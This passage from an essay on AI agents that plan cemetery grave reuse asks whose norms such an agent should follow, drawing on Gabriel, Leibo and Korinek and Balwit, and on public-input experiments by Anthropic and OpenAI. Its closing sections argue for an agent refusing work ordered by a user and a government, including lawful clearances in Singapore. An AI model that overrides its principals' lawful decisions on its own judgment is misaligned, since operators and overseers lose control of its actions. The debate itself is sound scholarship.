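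The formula explains why agents should ask about some things and not others. If the agent can easily undo an act, such as a change to a draft plan, H is close to zero, so asking wastes everyone's time and can do harm. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that too many requests for confirmation could train users to approve everything automatically, which would lower q for the questions that matter.

But the formula unfairly gives descendants less protection when they are harder to find. Suppose the dead were poor or enslaved, and nobody kept records of their families, so letters and notices would reach only one objector in ten. Then q is 0.1, asking is worth £17 a grave, and under the formula the agent should not ask, even though the chance that someone cares has not changed.

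Even when the families are easy to find, the calculation conflicts with a real side constraint because it puts a price on their objection. If land values push the saving above £20,000, H − S turns negative, and by this calculation the agent should not ask even if asking is free, because it would go ahead whatever the answer. The law for London's council cemeteries instead treats a relative's objection as a veto.

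Making H infinite does not fix this. The agent would then have to ask about every grave with any chance of an objection, at any cost. It could not dig even if it heard no objection, because asking never reaches everybody. In the example, a grave that drew no objection would still have about a 0.5% chance of a serious one that the agent had not heard. This is the same problem D'Alessandro describes, that a prohibition that covers every small risk leaves no act permitted.

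### Constraining the procedure

Burial law avoids this problem without having to weigh the objection. To reuse a grave, a London council must give notice and wait six months, and it must stop if a person with the right to object does so. It doesn't have to be certain that nobody minds, which it could never be. The agent can know for certain whether it has taken those steps, so it can treat them as an absolute constraint, which no saving outweighs, and still act when it can't find out whether anyone minds.

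A developer could specify a constraint that varies by place in much the same way. A short fixed list would cover acts that are wrong everywhere, such as dumping the bones or hiding the work from relatives. Another fixed rule would require the agent, before doing anything irreversible to a grave, to establish the law for that ground, the cemetery's actual practice, any religious rules that apply there, and who can refuse. Until it had done so, it could prepare but not dig. The agent would use the calculation about asking only for inquiries beyond this minimum, such as whether to send a second letter or pay a genealogist.

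This approach combines the designs so that each covers a failure in another. The agent would learn of the problem in Cork from practice, though not from the law. Asking the community would reveal the problem with the Jewish section, which both the statute and the register would miss. The agent would have the same duty to look for people who can refuse, even if they were hard to find.

The agent could still do most of the work for the 80-year plan on the first day without disturbing any remains. It could sort the graves by date, list those with a grave right still in force, draft the notices and get a price for the neighbouring field. A council could still meet the notice requirement in form only, by pinning its notice to a gate that no descendant passes. The agent could suggest a better place, but it would need a rule about adequate notice to refuse to continue.

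## Whose norms should an AI follow when they conflict?

What counts as adequate notice depends on who writes the rule. A council that wants to reuse the ground may require only a notice on the gate, while descendants may require the council to spend years searching for them. An AI agent can find out the law, the custom and the names of everyone entitled to object, and still face conflicting norms. It then has to know whose norms take priority, and more facts about graves won't settle that.

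### Two hard cases

In the first case, everyone is acting in good faith. Cork's council hires a planning firm in Drammen, where cemeteries routinely reuse lapsed graves. A planner at the firm asks an AI agent which graves in Cork to reuse, and the agent finds the council's non-perpetuity graves, to which no family holds a right. The planner is in Norway, the graves are in Ireland, and the company that trained the agent is in California.

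The second case adds a hypothetical AI agent to the events in Zhoukou in the summer of 2012. An official asks the agent to schedule the flattening of family tombs in 40 villages so that farmers can plough the land. The local government has ordered the clearance, and the families oppose it.

At least six parties or procedures could have the final say. The table shows what the agent would do under each.

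| Whose norms | Cork graves, user in Drammen | Zhoukou tombs, families object |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Apply the company's default, if it has one | Help or refuse, as the company chooses |
| The user's | Reuse the graves | Flatten the tombs |
| The law of the place | No clear answer | Flatten them, at least until November 2012 |
| The community whose dead are affected | Probably leave them, but it is unclear who speaks for these dead | Leave them |
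| A minimum shared by all | Treat the remains decently; no answer on reuse | Treat the remains decently; no answer on moving them |
| A public process | Depends on who takes part | Depends on who takes part |

Only the user's norms settle both cases outright, and both times in favour of disturbing the graves.

### The developer and the user

A developer can't avoid deciding how its model behaves when instructions don't cover a case, because leaving the matter alone also produces a default. The developer is easy to find, criticise and sue, but nobody in Cork or Zhoukou chose it to make that decision. Training the model on ordinary people's ratings may not bring in the public's values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that companies can give raters precise instructions. The raters then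 work less like voters than like a jury applying someone else's rules.

In Zhoukou, the AI developer could make its agent refuse, and many readers would be glad. It could also make the agent refuse a family in Potamia who wanted to exhume their mother. The developer would make both decisions from thousands of miles away, and its model's moral opinions might be closest to Germany's, as were those of the model Pourdavood tested.

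Making AI agents more obedient would only worsen the harm that users can do to other people with them. Users do have a better claim to know what a job requires, and an agent that disputes every order isn't much use. But an agent can serve its user well and still harm others. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, and socially aligned if it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation system to keep people on his social network. It works, but political polarisation rises sharply, and he carries on. The system has done what he wanted at other people's expense. An official in Zhoukou would be equally pleased with an agent that scheduled the flattening of graves efficiently.

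Social alignment does not fully resolve these conflicts, because Korinek and Balwit would include the people affected only "to the extent that society views this as desirable". The Cork case involves two societies with different views, and in Zhoukou the government that claims to act for society is clearing the tombs.

### The law and the families

Following the law of the place would at least rule out Norwegian law, because the bodies and the ground are in Ireland. But Ireland has no outright national ban on reuse, so the agent would still find no clear answer in Irish law.

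In Zhoukou, legal requirements differed over time and between levels of government. Until November 2012, the agent would have had little legal reason to refuse. After the central government changed the rules that month, the agent would have continued if it followed local officials and stopped if it followed the central government.

An AI still has a good reason to follow a law that seems wrong. People who lose under a law can sometimes change it through a court or a legislature, but they can't change a model's training that way. An AI that overrides the law whenever it disagrees puts its developer above the legislature. This argument is much weaker where those people can't vote or sue.

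The families have the most to lose, and they know what the graves mean. In Zhoukou they clearly objected. But giving every family a veto would keep the land out of use permanently, and many critics of the campaign accepted that China needed some kind of funeral reform.

In Cork it isn't obvious whom to ask. Some families asked for a non-perpetuity grave because it was the only way into a cemetery they cared about. They might accept reuse more readily than their neighbours, or they might be especially hurt to lose a place they had worked to get, so we can't infer what they want from the general dislike of reuse in the city.

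Even a direct answer from a family can mislead. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people with little hope of anything better may come to want less. Norani Masuni said of her sister's grave in Singapore, "what can we do?", which a survey could easily have recorded as no objection.

### Fair principles instead of the true morality

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers shouldn't try to find the true morality and program it into machines. Every major theory in Western philosophy has implications that most people find hard to accept, or leaves important questions open, so none is likely to be the whole truth. Even someone who found the true theory could not count on persuading everyone else with evidence and argument, because of what John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one doctrine into a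 powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could lead to a form of domination.

So he asks how people who disagree could choose principles for AI fairly. One of his answers uses Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for a limited subject for different reasons. A rabbi, a Greek villager and an English atheist could all agree that nobody may send human bones to landfill. The rabbi might appeal to Jewish law, the villager to her duty to her mother, and the atheist to the feelings of the living.

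Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which he called a modus vivendi. Parties to a truce keep to it because they aren't strong enough to get more, whereas parties to an overlapping consensus each think the shared principle is right, so they keep to it even when the balance of power shifts. By that standard the consensus about graves is incomplete, because people have mostly protected their own dead out of conviction but have often respected strangers' dead only when somebody could force them to.

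Gabriel finds it appealing to align an AI with the principles of justice its own society accepts, but he thinks this approach has three limits. Some popular local practices are oppressive, decent groups with different ideas of right and wrong still come into conflict, and advanced AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide up by country. He therefore looks for a global consensus, and his leading candidate is human rights, which people have defended on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds.

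Human rights are of limited help in the two cases. The most widely accepted ones protect living people from violence and interference. The most relevant to graves is probably the right to private and family life, which the European Court of Human Rights applied when Russia withheld the bodies of the Nalchik attackers. That reasoning might support the families in Zhoukou, although the court has no authority in China. The same reasoning would be much harder to apply to a grave in Cork whose occupant has no known relatives.

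Gabriel acknowledges that agreement on principles can also be partly verbal. He cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. "Respect for the dead" would fit on such a list, and Cork and Drammen could both endorse it without changing their practices.

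Another of Rawls's ideas is more useful here. He imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel applies this to AI in general, but it also works well for graves. A woman who might turn out to be either Mary, the Irish migrant, or a mother in Potamia would be foolish to choose a universal ban on opening graves or universal permission to open them. She would be safer with a rule that required timely notice to families, a hearing for them and decent treatment of the remains. She might hesitate to give every family a permanent veto, because she could also turn out to be someone who can't afford a grave. This reasoning is enough to condemn forced clearance at the speed of Zhoukou's, but not to settle whether to wait 75 years or 100.

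### Norms that fit the setting

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, doubt that AI needs a foundation of shared moral principles. They reject the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. Gabriel also expects disagreement to last, but he hopes people can still agree on some principles. Leibo and colleagues instead trust courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise to let people live together without such agreement.

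One proposal is to judge an AI by whether its behaviour is appropriate to its setting. The AI would need detailed information about where it was and whom it was dealing with. Communities could customise its norms, and it would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Several overlapping authorities would govern it. In a 2024 paper on this proposal, a developer supplies a base model with fundamental safeguards, and each community adapts its own copy.

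A useful argument against a universal code comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguished the "thick" morality of a particular culture from "thin" principles such as preventing harm. People learn both together and feel a breach of either just as strongly, so they can't easily tell which of their rules other cultures share. Mary's reaction to grave reuse fits this well. Developers who try to list only thin principles may likewise include thick ones from their own culture.

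Leibo and colleagues are too optimistic about commonsense constraints. They discuss an old example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. They argue that a language model can already make this distinction, and that a user can just tell it to behave as a human janitor would. But norms for reusing graves differ between Cork and Drammen, so an agent told to behave like a human gravedigger would also need information about where the gravedigger works. Even then, the gap between models' knowledge and agents' behaviour suggests that the agent might not follow the local norm.

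With that information, their approach handles the Cork case well. The relevant setting is the cemetery, wherever the planner is, and people in Cork don't reuse graves. Zhoukou is harder because officials and villagers are two communities with an interest in the same tombs. Each could customise its own agent, and the agents would then follow conflicting norms. Leibo and colleagues hope that people will often be able to leave a community whose norms they dislike. They accept that leaving can involve sacrifices, which for a family in Zhoukou would include leaving its ancestors' graves behind.

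Leibo and colleagues want institutions to keep such conflicts from getting out of control. This aim counts against the Zhoukou campaign, because families responded by rebuilding a million or more tombs. But a standard based on stability tends to protect people in proportion to the trouble they can cause. New York's council could safely ignore the black petitioners of 1788, and the state acted only after a riot. Leibo and colleagues accept that coercion and inertia can also keep a society stable, though Rawls would have called the result a truce.

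### Local norms that an agent should refuse

Leibo and colleagues admit that "appropriate" doesn't mean "good", and mention slavery as a practice that people once considered appropriate. The slaveholders of Lagos who threw bodies on a rubbish dump were probably not breaking any norm their neighbours enforced, so an AI that had learned its norms from them would have helped them dispose of bodies this way.

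The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that people should not defer to norms like these. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she rejects the argument that the world should preserve diverse customs as it might a dying language. Languages don't harm people, she replies, but customs often do, so someone can want to save Cornish without wanting to save domestic violence. She also denies that a culture has a single view. Its members argue, borrow from others and change their minds, and what outsiders take for tradition may be the opinion of its most powerful members.

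Gabriel partly agrees. He writes that governing a territory can't be enough to give someone the right to decide how AI is used there, unless people accept "a naive form of cultural relativism". He would allow constraints against oppressive practices even where those practices are popular.

A universalist agent could refuse the work in Zhoukou because senior officials had exempted their own families' tombs, which is hard to justify by any standard that treats people as equals. Another universalist could support the work because farmland feeds the living. A standard based on human welfare can support either side, depending on how much weight a family's bond with its dead receives.

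Universalists have also been confident and wrong about how to treat the dead. The missionaries and officials who made the Wari' bury their relatives must have thought burial was basic decency, but many Wari' thought it sadder to be buried than eaten. An agent has much firmer grounds for refusing a local norm when those affected, like the families in Zhoukou, reject it.

### Asking a thousand people

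If none of these authorities has a clear right to write the rules, developers could ask the public. Gabriel sees voting and discussion as a source of legitimacy, because people have better reason to accept a rule they helped to make. He also warns that voting may produce no consistent answer. Suppose three equal groups vote on what to do with some old graves. The first prefers leaving them alone, then lift and deepen, then an ossuary; the second prefers lift and deepen, then an ossuary, then leaving them alone; and the third prefers an ossuary, then leaving them alone, then lift and deepen. Two thirds of voters prefer leaving the graves alone to lift and deepen, two thirds prefer lift and deepen to an ossuary, and two thirds prefer an ossuary to leaving the graves alone, so whichever option is chosen, a majority would have preferred a different one.

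*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

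To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted participants into opinion groups by their votes. They estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, then multiplied these shares to get the statement's score. Suppose all 980 people in one group agree with a statement, but only 10 of the 20 in another do. The statement has 99% support but scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, well below the effective cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", but this seems unfair because the method can give 20 people this much influence.

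However, the objection is right about minorities that the software doesn't detect, and it found only two groups. If 20 people in a group of 500 disagreed with a statement, and everyone else in both groups agreed, the statement would score 0.96 and pass easily. In a survey about reusing graves, 20 observant Jews could be outvoted in this way.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The one trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and did about as well as the other at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Anthropic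 later added a disability rights principle from this work to Claude 3's constitution. But Huang, Liao and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and resolving such conflicts is the difficult part of both grave cases.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked alternative replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same replies by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. They differed mostly on political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica.

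OpenAI made those decisions in an internal review and did not check the final proposals with the participants. Participants had to read English, which would have excluded most of the villagers in Zhoukou. OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public input. The Collective Intelligence Project runs a broader effort called Global Dialogues. These recurring surveys about AI each reach about a thousand people across dozens of countries, but no developer has to act on the results.

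Better sampling would not solve the problem for local rules. A representative sample of 1,000 people from around the world would include about 170 from China and would have a roughly even chance of including nobody from Ireland. Its answers could reasonably help set minimum rules for everyone, but they have no special authority over what happens to graves in Cork.

### The same words, read differently

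Even a minimum that everyone accepts may not mean the same thing everywhere. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand, about values that appear in most AI ethics codes. The experts gave these values different meanings from those in the codes, though they did not reject them. They described privacy as something that families and communities share, whereas in the codes it usually means an individual's control over data. They connected transparency with being able to question a decision and trust the people behind it, and their idea of fairness included whether people could access a system at all.

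Such differences could matter a great deal when an AI agent works for a cemetery. The agent might trace one great-niece, obtain her consent and record that the family is willing. If the family makes such decisions together, her consent doesn't establish that the family agrees.

The study's method may exaggerate the differences. The interviewers asked people to define each value "based on your cultural context", which could encourage them to look for something distinctive. Fourteen experts also can't represent ten countries, as Oguine and colleagues acknowledge. The interviews are good evidence that these readings exist, but not of how common they are.

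Oguine and colleagues' criticism of consultation doesn't depend on numbers. They warn of "participatory extraction", in which communities supply local knowledge that improves a system but can't refuse anything. OpenAI's consultation is open to this criticism, and so is the American law on planned excavations on federal land, under which tribes must be consulted but have no veto. A relative who can veto the reuse of a grave in a London cemetery has much more power than those tribes or the people OpenAI consulted.

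### One system in many countries

A cemetery manager with unusual views affects only one cemetery, but a model that thousands of cemeteries use can make the same mistake in all of them. Each manager will see only a plan that looks sensible.

Suppose the model's default plan is to wait 100 years and then lift and deepen. Umeå would be free to reject it, but a busy manager with a ready-made plan has little reason to pay for another. After some decades, the registers in Umeå and Cork might look much like London's. If developers then trained new models on those registers, the models would learn the default as local custom, much as someone surveying Ghana's public cemeteries could mistake the effect of British law for Ghanaian tradition.

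Deferring fully to local authority avoids that problem but creates a worse one in places like Zhoukou. To carry out the campaign, officials there needed people who could stall or leak documents, as Zhao did with the list of exempted officials. An agent that adopts the norms of whoever is in charge removes that check, both for the current government and for any that follows.

A reasonable compromise would divide authority among a public process, local law, the user and the family. The public process, wider than any so far, would write a short list of minimum rules that no user, company or government could override. The law of the place where the grave lies would set further limits, and the user would choose within them. Even where the law allowed it, outsiders who wanted to do something irreversible to a grave would first have to make a real effort to find the family, and stop if the family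 objected. A family opening its own tomb would not face this extra requirement.

Under this arrangement, the agent would tell the planner in Drammen that reuse goes against custom in Cork, and would not schedule digging until the council had looked for the families. In Zhoukou, it would help plan the moves that families had agreed to and refuse to schedule the rest.

Singapore is harder because families there cannot veto clearance. The agent would have to refuse work that a government had ordered, an Islamic council had approved and many families had expected. A foreign company's idea of consent would then override all three. But if the agent made an exception for Singapore, it would be relying on a religious council whose mufti the state appoints. The case for an exception is strongest for graves dug after November 1998, because families could know about the 15-year limit before they buried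 anyone, and much weaker for graves from the 1970s.
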